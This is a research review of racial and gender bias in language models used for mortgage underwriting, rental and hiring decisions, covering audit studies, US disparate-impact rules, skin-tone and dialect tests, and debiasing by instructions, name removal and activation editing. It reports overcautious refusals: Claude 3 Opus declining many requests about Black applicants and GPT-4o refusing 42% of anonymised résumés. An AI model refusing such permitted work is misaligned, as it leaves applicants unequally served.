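Credit records can pass on older inequalities in a similar way. A family with little wealth is more likely to miss a payment when someone loses a job, and the missed payment stays on the record after that person is working again.

In a study of actual mortgage lending, *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) found that underwriting software that isn't given applicants' race was less likely to approve minority applicants, who tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to their means. Measurable risk factors explained most of the racial gap in lenders' denials. Whether such a gap is lawful depends on whether the factors behind it are justified.

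### Mortgage applications with race and credit score altered

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, ran a correspondence audit on models available in April 2024. They used 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022, which listed details such as income, debt, loan amount and property value. The public data omit credit scores, so the researchers made six versions of each application, combining one of three assigned scores (640, 715 or 790) with a label identifying the applicant as Black or white. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, the main model they tested, whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to charge, between 3% and 10%.

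The regression gave each of the 1,000 loans its own baseline, so it compared versions of the same application. Changing "White" to "Black" in the applications lowered the approval rate by 8.5 percentage points and raised the interest rate by 0.35 percentage points.

The penalty was larger for weaker applications, with an estimated approval gap of about 14 points at a credit score of 640 and 3 points at 790. On a $334,000 loan, a Black borrower with a credit score of 654 would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years at the model's rates, or $99 a month.

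Bowen and colleagues equate the approval gap to a 120-point drop in a white applicant's credit score. That figure averages two very different effects. A 61-point drop in score lowered approval by 6.7 percentage points for Black applicants but by only 1.9 for white ones. At the rate for white applicants, a score would have to fall by roughly 270 points to match the approval gap, far outside the range tested. Their comparison for interest rates, about 30 points, is sounder because credit scores affected both groups' rates to a similar degree.

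The team found no significant gender gap. Applications labelled Hispanic were 1.2 points less likely to be approved than those that didn't state race, and applications labelled Black were 7.7 points less likely.

Seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, but their approval decisions varied widely. The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 approved 74% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, while GPT-4 approved 87% of each group. Meta's two Llama 3 models approved nearly everyone, so their approval rates could barely differ by race. Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every request about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant, and its refusals often cited the mention of race. Though meant as a safeguard, these refusals would have led to unequal treatment if a lender had relied on the model.

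When the researchers added "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap disappeared and its interest-rate gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. Telling it to comply with fair lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap. They tested these instructions on one model with race stated openly, which is probably the easiest case for a model to correct.

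### Names and cities instead of stated race

A lender is unlikely to put an applicant's race in a prompt, but names and addresses are hard to avoid. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) therefore added two experiments with GPT-4 Turbo to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. One used names that more than 80% of survey respondents had perceived as Black or white. The other used the cities with the largest and smallest shares of Black residents in each state.

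| Signal | Lower approval for Black applicants or cities (points) | Higher interest rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Name | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| City | 0.3, could be chance | 0.06 |

The gaps shrank to between a sixth and a third of their former size with names, and shrank even more with cities. The city result is harder to interpret because a model may associate a city with falling house prices or other risks to a lender.

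In the expanded study, the researchers also tested whether the penalty reflected real risk. They matched 1,000 loans to later repayment records and gave the model each borrower's true credit score. When the prompt also stated the borrower's actual race, the model set rates 0.43 points higher for Black borrowers with similar finances. When it didn't, the difference was 0.06 points and could have been due to chance. Black borrowers were an estimated 2.5 percentage points less likely to fall behind on payments, but the margin of error was more than 8 points either way. The study therefore found no sign that the penalty reflected real risk, though it can't exclude a modest difference in risk.

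Slides that Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) prepared under the same title for a January conference still use the GPT-4 Turbo results. The findings are best read as evidence about older models. The few available loan results for newer models tend towards the opposite bias or little bias. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 favoured applicants described as ethnic minorities, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant racial or gender gap in lending across five models from 2026.

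### Identical finances, different neighbourhoods

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, signalled race through the neighbourhood alone. They started with real applications that lenders had denied in 2023, all for homes in areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. For each one, they found a mostly white area in the same metropolitan region with a similar income. They gave the models each application twice, changing only the area's income and its percentage of minority residents. This produced 8,373 pairs.

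A model that denied a loan also had to choose from nine standard reasons that US lenders report to the government. The table shows the average gap in denials across five states and three groups and, for each model, one of the more striking differences in the reasons it gave. The reasons come only from pairs in which the model denied both versions.

| Model | Extra denials in minority areas (points) | A reason given more often in minority areas |
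|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | Collateral: 39.7% against 25.4% (Hispanic areas, New York) |
| Llama Open-Finance 8B | 8.8 | Insufficient cash: 35.3% against 18.0% (Hispanic areas, New York) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | Incomplete application: 78.1% against 66.7% (Black areas, Illinois) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | "Other": 51.3% against 7.7% (Hispanic areas, New York) |

Mistral would pass an audit that looked only at approvals, but its reasons for denial differed. This matters to applicants because a denial for "other" gives them nothing to fix or dispute. US lending rules require lenders to state specific reasons. The Llama model specialised in finance cited credit history more often in minority areas in 7 of 15 comparisons, although the prompt contained no credit history.

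The models didn't copy these reasons from the lenders. Three of the four models gave reasons that matched the real lender's slightly less well when the application kept its original minority neighbourhood than when it had a white one. Agarwal and colleagues also cite research in which lenders mentioned collateral less often for applicants of colour than for comparable white applicants, the reverse of what the models did.

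The "no bias" result from GPT-4 Turbo did not hold for other models. Telling Llama 3.1 to ignore the neighbourhood's make-up cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but asking it to act as a fair lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Reminding Qwen to follow the law raised its gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

The gaps are probably larger than a lender would see. The prompt gave no credit score, so the models had little information to judge applicants by, and it listed the percentage of minority residents as if it were an underwriting factor. Lenders had already denied every application in the study, and GPT-4 Turbo's racial gap was widest for weak applications. The study also used a prompt format that at least three of the models weren't trained on, which could have weakened the anti-bias instructions in particular. Although the study appeared in November 2026, all four models are small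 and come from an older generation.

### US disparate-impact rules in housing

The Fair Housing Act covers renting, selling and financing homes. A rental score that does not use race as an input can normally be challenged only through a disparate impact claim, and the federal government is withdrawing its support for such claims.

The Supreme Court held in Inclusive Communities (2015) that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, which challenge practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, even if the harm is unintentional. A 2023 rule from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) sets out a three-step test for deciding these claims. In a case about a rental score, the tenant would first have to show that the score excludes more people of one race. The company would then have to show that the score serves a legitimate purpose, such as predicting unpaid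 rent. The tenant could still win by showing that a less discriminatory method, perhaps one that takes vouchers into account, would serve that purpose.

HUD (2026) published a proposal on January 14 to remove its disparate-impact regulations. Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that courts would then decide when disparate-impact claims can succeed, without a test from the agency to guide them. The proposal can't overturn the Supreme Court's decision allowing these claims, so people could still bring them, but the outcomes could become less predictable and vary more from court to court.

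According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026), HUD won a challenge to the disparate impact rule in a district court in September 2023, and the challengers appealed. In December 2025, HUD told the appeals court that it intended to reconsider the rule.

Enforcement had changed before the proposal appeared. The National Apartment Association, a landlords' trade body, reports in *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* that HUD decided in September 2025 to prioritise claims of intentional discrimination, and that it withdrew some of its guidance. That December, the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its civil rights regulations, which cover federally funded programmes.

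In response, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on September 17, 2026, promising to enforce the law themselves and stating that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable, including in housing and lending. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) welcomed the guidance and said the administration was still moving to eliminate the disparate-impact standard. The 2023 rule stays in force until HUD completes the repeal or a court strikes the rule down.

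State officials can enforce their own states' laws whatever HUD decides, but those laws differ, so a renter's protection may increasingly depend on where they live. Tenants can also still bring their own lawsuits, as the SafeRent plaintiffs did, but under HUD's new priorities they and their lawyers would have to do more of the work of obtaining and analysing a company's scores.

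## Skin tone in photographs and dialect in text

Names, colleges and gendered adjectives only hint at an applicant's race or gender. A photograph shows skin colour directly, and many language models can now read images. Dialect can also suggest an applicant's race, even if nothing else in the application does. Researchers have tested photographs and dialect much less than names, and few of the experiments resemble a real hiring or housing decision.

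### Measuring skin tone

Researchers have often sorted skin tones with the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical scale of six types that describes how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) notes that the scale was first used for mostly white populations and represents darker skin poorly.

The Monk Skin Tone Scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed with Google, has ten tones, numbered from lightest to darkest. It describes how skin looks and doesn't tie a tone to a racial category. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) reports that recent studies increasingly use it, but that software still can't reliably identify a person's tone in everyday photographs. Lighting, the camera and the background can shift a person's apparent tone by more than one step. The same problem affects researchers who calculate tone from the colours in an image, as Mucher, Pham and colleagues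 (2026) do in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*.

### Judging character from a face

Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Ask Me Again Differently*, used the Monk scale to test five small open-weight models: BLIP-2, PaliGemma 2, LLaVA 1.5, Phi-4-multimodal and Qwen2.5-VL. Their test, GRAS (gender, race, age and skin tone), has 5,010 photographs of faces, 1,440 of them for the skin-tone comparison and the rest for the other three traits.

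The researchers asked each model whether the person in the photograph had a certain trait. They chose 50 very positive traits, such as "honest" and "polite", and 50 very negative ones, such as "cruel" and "corrupt", leaving out traits like "happy" that a photograph might show. They worded each question in five ways, including "Is the person in the image polite?" and "Does the person look polite?" This made about 2.5 million questions per model. For each question, they recorded the probability that the model would answer "yes".

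The GRAS Bias Score counts the traits for which these probabilities differed significantly between groups with at least one of the five wordings. It averages the counts for the four characteristics:

Score = (gender + race + age + skin tone) / 4

A model that showed differences for every trait would score 100. The five models scored between 98 and 100. LLaVA 1.5 scored lowest, with a skin-tone difference for every trait except "brave" and "heroic".

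Malik and colleagues describe 0 as the score of an unbiased model, but such a model would score between about 5 and 23, because each trait has five chances to produce a false positive and chance alone makes one test in twenty significant. Scores of 98 and above are far too high to be due to chance. However, the score doesn't measure the size of the differences, so a tiny difference counts as much as a huge one.

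The direction of the differences is more informative. The table shows the share of traits for which people with each skin tone got an above-average probability of "yes", averaged here over the five models.

| Monk tone | Positive traits | Negative traits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lightest) | 7% | 26% |
| 2 | 72% | 6% |
| 3 | 38% | 0% |
| 4 | 82% | 2% |
| 5 | 88% | 2% |
| 6 | 60% | 1% |
| 7 | 5% | 38% |
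| 8 | 10% | 91% |
| 9 | 10% | 98% |
| 10 (darkest) | 17% | 80% |

The three darkest tones did worst by far, except in BLIP-2, which linked tone 10 with only 10% of the negative traits. Tones 4 and 5 did best, and the lightest tone did about as badly as the darkest ones on positive traits, so the models didn't simply prefer lighter skin.

Four of the five models linked women with more positive traits than men, and all five linked men with far more negative traits. For Phi-4-multimodal, men were above average on 98% of the negative traits and women on none.

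Skin tone may not have caused all of the differences in the table. The photographs show different people, Malik and colleagues didn't control for facial expression, and some combinations of age and gender were scarce among the three lightest tones. The choice of photographs or labels can also affect the results a lot. In the race comparison, which used a separate set of photographs, PaliGemma 2 linked Black people with 86% of the positive traits and 26% of the negative ones. In the skin-tone comparison, it linked the three darkest tones with at most 28% of the positive traits and at least 82% of the negative ones.

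Judging whether someone looks polite also differs from deciding whether to hire them, since the models had no application to assess. The only good answer to most of the questions is that you can't tell from a photograph. The results are evidence that these models associate dark skin with bad character, but they don't show how often that association would keep an applicant from getting an interview.

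### Photographs in hiring questions

In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed 1,505 real face photographs to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and asked questions such as whether to interview a candidate with enough experience and qualifications for the job. On average, the rate of unfavourable answers in hiring differed by 2.2 percentage points between men and women, and by 1.9 points between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates. Some models favoured women. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, gave unfavourable answers 3.5% of the time for men and 0.8% for women.

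The researchers didn't test whether such gaps could be due to chance, and the faces were matched only for the broad mix of age, race and gender. They consider unjustified guessing a bigger problem than unequal treatment. On hiring questions that couldn't be answered from a face, such as whether a person in aviation was a pilot or a flight attendant, the models guessed about 30% of the time instead of choosing "cannot tell".

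These guesses can follow stereotypes. In *Beauty and the Bias* (2025), models chose between two jobs, such as dentist and dental hygienist, for the person in a photograph. Gender significantly affected the choice in 16 to 18 of 19 stereotyped pairs for Qwen2, Pixtral and LLaVA 1.5. In a separate test of racially stereotyped pairs, race affected Gemma's choice in 4 of 19.

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) gave four models images of résumés for five occupations, with and without an AI-generated headshot that matched the applicant's age, race and gender. The models scored each résumé from 0 to 100. The researchers then estimated the direct effect of gender, which is the part of the score gap between men and women that education, experience, names and addresses don't explain.

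Adding a photograph noticeably increased this effect in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and occupation, but the detailed estimates show that it shrank in another 8. The biggest change was in InternVL2's scores for construction labourers, where the advantage for men rose from 0.1 to 7.4 points. Every other direct effect with a photograph was below 2 points.

### The same photograph with a different face

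Photographs of people of different races usually also differ in clothes, background and pose. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept these the same by editing only the face. They started with 48 photographs of people in six occupations and used an image generator to make ten versions of each, covering five racial groups and two genders.

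In the task closest to hiring, a model acted as a hiring manager and recommended a salary after seeing a photograph and a short biography. Each photograph appeared with 50 biographies for the same occupation, so every version of a face had the same career histories. The table shows the number of occupations, out of six, in which the apparent race or gender of the face had a statistically significant effect on the recommended salary.

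| Model | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 |

GPT-5 had only one significant result out of twelve, which could easily be chance. Llama's response to race was significant in every occupation, which is unlikely to be chance. The racial gaps varied in direction between occupations and were largest for chief executives, where some models recommended much lower pay for faces that weren't white.

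The models showed stronger preferences when they had to choose which of two versions of a person earned more. They usually picked men over women, and they rarely picked Black women. But they were instructed to estimate how society might judge people by appearance, even if the judgement reflected a stereotype. A model that can recognise a stereotype would answer this way whether or not the stereotype would affect its hiring decisions.

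Even this experiment doesn't isolate skin colour, because the editing instructions changed skin tone and facial features together. The most direct evidence would come from showing models photographs of job applicants that differ only in skin tone, but no published experiment seems to have done this. None of the photograph studies described here tested decisions about tenants.

Researchers should be able to use current image editors to give one face several skin tones from the Monk scale, keeping its features and the lighting the same, and attach each version to the same résumé or rental application. They would need tones at least two or three steps apart, since a smaller difference could look like a change in lighting.

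### Judging people by their dialect

African American English has its own grammar. For example, "She be working late" means that she usually works late. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether models judge people differently for writing in this dialect.

The researchers adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speaker. They paired tweets in African American English with standard American English versions that had the same meaning. They put each text into a prompt about the person who had said it, without mentioning race, and compared how likely the model was to continue the prompt with various adjectives or jobs. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

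The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal trials, they were also more likely to convict these speakers and sentence them to death. Yet when a prompt explicitly mentioned Black people, the models described them in fairly positive terms. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that this contrast was especially strong in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Post-training may therefore have led these models to describe Black people positively without removing the negative associations that dialect triggered.

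A tweet contains no qualifications, so the models had little except dialect to go on when assigning a job. The effect could be smaller with a full résumé, and most applicants write those in standard English. Dialect is more likely to matter in chat-based interviews and transcripts of recorded answers. Gaebler and colleagues included interview transcripts in their test of teaching applications, but each applicant's way of speaking stayed the same in every version, so their comparison couldn't detect a dialect penalty.

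Later work has found dialect bias in newer systems and in one of the tools used to train them. During post-training, developers often use a reward model, a program that scores a model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models often gave lower scores to texts in African American English than to matching texts in the mainstream dialect. The reward models' scores also matched human preferences about 4% less often, on average, for the African American English texts. A model trained with such scores could learn to favour the mainstream dialect even if no one intended it.

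The text that models first learn from may contribute too. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites estimates that African American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because quality filters remove it disproportionately.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026) had models link matched tweets in different dialects with stereotypical traits. The bias was stronger when a model saw both versions together, and stronger still when the prompt named the dialects. In the earlier contrast, naming race made the models more positive. The results may differ because naming a dialect prompts less caution than naming a racial group. Extra training reduced the average bias when models judged one tweet at a time, but didn't consistently reduce it in side-by-side comparisons.

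An employer who compares written answers side by side could therefore see more dialect bias than a test of single answers suggests. But Kondapally and colleagues measured traits, and Mire and colleagues measured reward model scores, so neither study shows whether current models still give speakers of African American English worse jobs.

### The wording of the job advertisement

An employer's language can also change how models treat applicants. The recruiter experiments in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* covered both gender and race. The models rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, how well a job suited equally qualified candidates.

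For gender, the researchers compared 20 advertisements that used words such as "competitive" and "decisive" with 20 that used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Women averaged 7.53 with the cooperative wording and 6.72 with the competitive wording. Men's scores fell much less, from 7.11 to 6.85, and that drop could be due to chance. Women therefore scored 0.42 points higher than men with the cooperative wording and 0.13 points lower with the competitive wording.

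The two sets also advertised different jobs, such as sales strategist and patient care coordinator. Women's scores still fell by 0.69 points when the researchers removed the job titles, and the titles alone had no significant effect. But a description of a care job can be recognised as one without its title, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the wording from that of the type of work.

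The race experiment used the same job titles for both versions, which avoided this problem. One version welcomed candidates from under-represented backgrounds, and the other used the exclusionary phrases about cultural fit.

| Candidate | Inclusive wording | Exclusionary wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
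| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |

White candidates had the lowest average with both the inclusive and the exclusionary wording. The researchers describe the larger drops for other candidates as a penalty, but the exclusionary phrases mostly removed an advantage those candidates had with the inclusive wording.

When the models played job seekers instead, the exclusionary wording did put white applicants ahead, with an average interest of 7.42 against 6.88 for Black applicants. The wording lowered interest by 0.73 points for job seekers with no race specified, 0.68 for those labelled white and 1.60 for those labelled Black.

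## Instructions, name removal and editing inside the model as remedies

An employer whose screening model treats applicants differently by race or gender can instruct the model to avoid bias or remove names from the applications. With an open-weight model, the employer can also edit the activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Instructions cost almost nothing but are unreliable. Removing names stops the names themselves from having an effect but leaves other clues to race and gender. Editing has worked best in realistic hiring tests, though researchers have tried it on only a few models.

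### Sentences that worked on Claude 2.0

The case for instructions rests largely on *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, in which Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic tested the company's Claude 2.0 model in 2023. They used a language model to generate 96 kinds of decision about a person and write a one-paragraph question for each, with blanks for age, race and gender. They kept the 70 questions that were well constructed and in which "yes" was clearly good for the person. The questions covered job offers, mortgages and a rental application, as well as parole, tourist visas and a figure skating competition. Filling the blanks with every combination of nine ages, five racial groups and three genders gave 9,450 questions. In a second version, a name and pronouns signalled race and gender.

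The researchers recorded the probability *p* that the model would answer "yes" and converted it to log odds, ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)], because a probability near 0 or 1 can move only slightly before reaching that limit. They then estimated how much each trait shifted the log odds compared with those for a 60-year-old white man. An increase of 1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%.

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white racial group, and it was less favourable to people over 60. The racial gaps were much smaller when race was indicated only by a name, and the gap for Black names could have been due to chance. The overall pattern held when the researchers rewrote the questions as bulleted lists, in an anxious tone, with spelling mistakes, or with coded phrases about wanting a "clean-cut all-American type".

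Tamkin and colleagues then added various sentences to the end of each question. Two additions worked especially well:

- a warning that demographic characteristics must not influence the decision, that this ruled out discrimination for or against disadvantaged groups, and that breaking the rule would have legal consequences
- an explanation that the profile included personal details only because of a technical quirk, that using them was illegal, and that the model should decide as if someone had removed them

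Each brought the average shift down to about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to about 54%. A model could also achieve this by giving everyone the same answer, so the researchers compared its decisions with the original ones. The correlation was about 0.92, so the model still distinguished between cases much as before. The questions had no correct answers, so the test doesn't measure whether the decisions were good.

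### The same sentences on other models

Karvonen and Marks reused the legal warning almost word for word as one of their four instructions. When the request included Meta's description of itself, the three commercial models still favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points, averaged over the four instructions. Instructions also had mixed effects in the mortgage and housing-search tests. In the neighbourhood mortgage audit, Agarwal and colleagues found that instructions against bias also made models more likely to give "other" as the reason for denying applicants in minority areas.

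The effect can be drastic on very small models. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on short invented profiles of people applying for jobs or university places. Each profile appeared under Asian, Black, Latino and white names. To score bias, Nguyen and Tan counted each acceptance as 1 and each rejection as 0, took the standard deviation of the four decisions on each profile, averaged this over all profiles and multiplied by 100. The score is 0 if race never changes a decision and 50 if the model always accepts two groups and rejects the other two. The table shows the results for Gemma's hiring decisions.

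| Added sentence | Bias score | Applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 64% |
| Do not discriminate | 20.3 | 44% |
| Do not discriminate, as it is illegal and unethical | 20.6 | 28% |
| It is very important that demographics do not influence the decision | 0 | 0% |
| We do not support affirmative action | 0 | 0% |

With the last two sentences, Gemma got a perfect bias score because it rejected everyone, while Llama accepted nearly everyone. An employer who checked only for equal treatment would have concluded that the bias in both models had been fixed.

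### A name-blind instruction in Japan

Models of this size follow instructions poorly, so their failures are weak evidence about larger ones. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested five much larger models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B). They compared giving the models an instruction with removing names, using the same résumés.

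The researchers took 60 real US résumés, half from finance and half from healthcare, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 convert them to the *rirekisho*, the standard Japanese format. They paired 12 men's names with 12 women's names of similar popularity. The final sound and written character of each name strongly indicate gender, and the surname was always Sato, the most common in Japan. The researchers tested each model on every finance candidate as a manager and as a secretary, and on every healthcare candidate as a doctor and as a nurse. Across three conditions (the name alone, the name with an instruction, and no name), they made 43,200 requests, all in Japanese.

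In a study of five models by Hoffstedde and colleagues, women scored an average of 0.16 points higher than men with the same résumé, on a scale from 1 to 10. This is equivalent to a woman's name adding one point in about one case in six and changing nothing in the rest. The average covers 2,976 matched pairs, although the design should have produced 7,200, and the researchers don't explain the difference. Women also scored higher on "Japanese workplace cultural fit", although they hold only about 11% of management posts in Japan. Llama's gap was small enough to be chance, although the researchers describe the bias as present in all five models.

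In the second condition, the researchers told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The gap fell only from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that could be due to chance. The data make a reduction of more than about 0.07 points unlikely. In Llama, the gap grew after the instruction and became statistically significant. The researchers tested only one wording, so a better one may exist, but this one was about as explicit as an employer could make it.

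### Taking the name out

For the third condition, Hoffstedde and colleagues removed the names with a free program from OpenAI. The program is a small language model retrained to label the words in a text instead of writing new ones. In an example from OpenAI's *Privacy Filter Model Card*, the filter replaces a man's name, address and phone number with labels such as "private_person". The filter found every name in the Japanese study.

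Removing the names almost eliminated the gender gap, because the man's and woman's versions were then the same text. This shows that the names had caused the gap, but not that removing them would equalise the treatment of real men and women, whose résumés differ in other ways. The scores were also unstable. In 17% of pairs, the two identical copies received different scores even with random variation switched off. Because the scores were whole numbers, those copies differed by at least one point, several times the average gender gap.

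GPT-4o unexpectedly refused 42% of the requests that contained the "private person" label. Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute this to a clash with the model's safety filter. They excluded GPT-4o from the results on name removal, because the requests it answered may not have been typical of the rest. An employer's software might treat a refusal as a rejection or leave the application unread, so a measure meant to protect applicants could keep some of them from getting an interview. A different placeholder might have avoided the refusals, but the researchers didn't try one. Armstrong and colleagues found that even harmless-looking placeholders such as "Anonymous" and "Anonymized" can matter.

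### What a résumé reveals without a name

Tan and colleagues tested which personal details let Gemini 3 Flash identify an applicant's ethnicity and gender by adding the details in their Singapore experiment one type at a time. The table gives its accuracy as an F1 score, which is 1 when every answer is correct.

| Details on the résumé | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.47 |
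| Languages and activities | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.86 |
| All of these and hobbies | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Gender could be inferred only from several weak clues together. People did about as well as the model once they had every detail. In a follow-up, the researchers varied only the applicants' languages, which none of the jobs required. All four models they tested selected the version typical of a Chinese applicant most often.

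The clues were deliberately stereotypical, so applicants' demographics are probably harder to infer from real résumés. But an employer who removed all such clues would also lose useful information. Membership of a robotics club made an applicant look male in this experiment, but it may also be relevant when hiring an engineer. College names pose the same problem, as the test with Howard and Morehouse showed.

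Wording can also reveal an applicant's gender. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by chatbots. After the researchers anonymised the résumés and neutralised gendered language, a simple program that compares word frequencies could still predict the applicant's gender, very well for résumés by ChatGPT and Gemini and moderately well for those by Qwen 3. Applicants may be able to reduce these gender cues by leaving their name out when they ask a chatbot for help. The study doesn't test whether a screening model would treat applicants differently because of such wording.

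### Editing the activations

Because a model can infer race and gender from many details, Karvonen and Marks tried to neutralise the inference itself. Their method, affine concept editing, relies on the finding that a model often represents a concept as a direction in its activations. Shifting the activations along that direction strengthens or weakens the concept. They found the directions for race and gender using the invented scenarios from the Claude 2.0 study, not the résumés on which they would test the edit.

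Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method.

1. **Average the activations for each group.** The researchers run the model on texts about white people and on texts about Black people, and average the activations for each. Suppose the averages are (7, 6) and (1, 2).
2. **Find the scaled difference.** Subtracting one average from the other gives (6, 4). Each number is then divided by its standard deviation, so that one that varies widely for unrelated reasons doesn't dominate. If the standard deviations are 2 and 1, the result is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the race direction, (0.6, 0.8).
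3. **Find the midpoint.** An activation's position along the direction is the sum of the matching products. The white average is at 7 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 9.0 and the Black average is at 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2. The midpoint is 5.6.
4. **Move every activation to the midpoint.** With **v** as the activation, **u** as the direction and *b* as the midpoint, the edited activation is **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**.

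Suppose a white-named applicant's résumé produces the activation (6, 5). Its position along the race direction, (0.6, 0.8), is 7.6. This is 2 above the midpoint of 5.6, so the edit subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8), leaving (4.8, 3.4). A Black-named applicant's activation of (2, 3) is at 3.6, which is 2 below the midpoint, so the edit adds the same amount to give (3.2, 4.6). Both activations are now at 5.6. They still differ, but only at right angles to the race direction, where the edit leaves other information unchanged.

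Karvonen and Marks applied the edit for race and gender together, at every layer of the model and for every word or word fragment. They had first tried the simpler method of setting the position to zero, which worked for Gemma 2 and Mistral but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. It may have failed there because zero would rarely occur in normal use. In the example, both groups lie well above zero, whereas the midpoint lies between two ordinary values.

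### What the edit achieved and what it cost

In the tests with real company details, where race gaps had reached almost 12 points, editing inside the model usually brought the bias below 1 point and always below 2.5. It also worked when the researchers combined General Motors' text with the rule to accept only the top 10%, and when a college was the only clue to race.

To check whether the edit had damaged the models, the researchers tested them before and after it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table also shows how the edit changed the share of applicants each model accepted in the realistic hiring test.

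| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Loss (points) | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 0.10 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 0.48 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 1.11 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 3.71 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The knowledge losses are small except in Gemma 3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias. That could be true of Mistral, where treating everyone like the least favoured group would lower the average by several points. But correcting bias can't fully explain the change in Gemma 3 12B, which had favoured Black applicants by about 10 points and women by about 3. Raising everyone to the level of the most favoured group would have added roughly 6 or 7 points to the average, but acceptance rose by 13.5,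 so the edit must also have made the model more lenient in general.

In the test without company details, acceptance changed by at most 1.8 points, so this side effect depends on the request. Nobody measured whether the edited models still picked the better candidates. A general knowledge test is a poor substitute. To find out, an employer would need to compare the model's choices with those of experienced recruiters before and after the edit.

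### An earlier edit that transferred poorly

Nguyen and Tan had tried to edit race out of their two small models a few months earlier, with weaker results. They searched for the part of the activations that carried race by swapping it between applicants. If they had the right part, giving one applicant another's values for it should have the same effect as giving them the other's name. For Gemma, the best match used 500 of the 2,048 dimensions and predicted the effect of a new name in up to 85% of cases. The researchers then replaced each applicant's values in that part with the average for all four racial groups.

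Averaging the race values inside the model lowered Gemma's bias score from 13.5 to 5.8 for university admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 for hiring. The score does not show that the admissions gap changed direction. Gemma admitted 62% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants before the edit, and 57.5% and 63% after it. Deleting the race values instead made Gemma reject every job applicant. In Llama, averaging reduced bias in admissions but not in hiring.

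The researchers' edit for admissions decisions also reduced Gemma's bias in hiring, but it failed when they put the applicant's details in a bulleted list instead of a sentence, cutting Gemma's admission rate from 41% to 4%. When the profile stated race outright, the edit sharply reduced bias, but replacing the whole layer's activations with an average worked nearly as well, so the improvement had little to do with finding race in particular.

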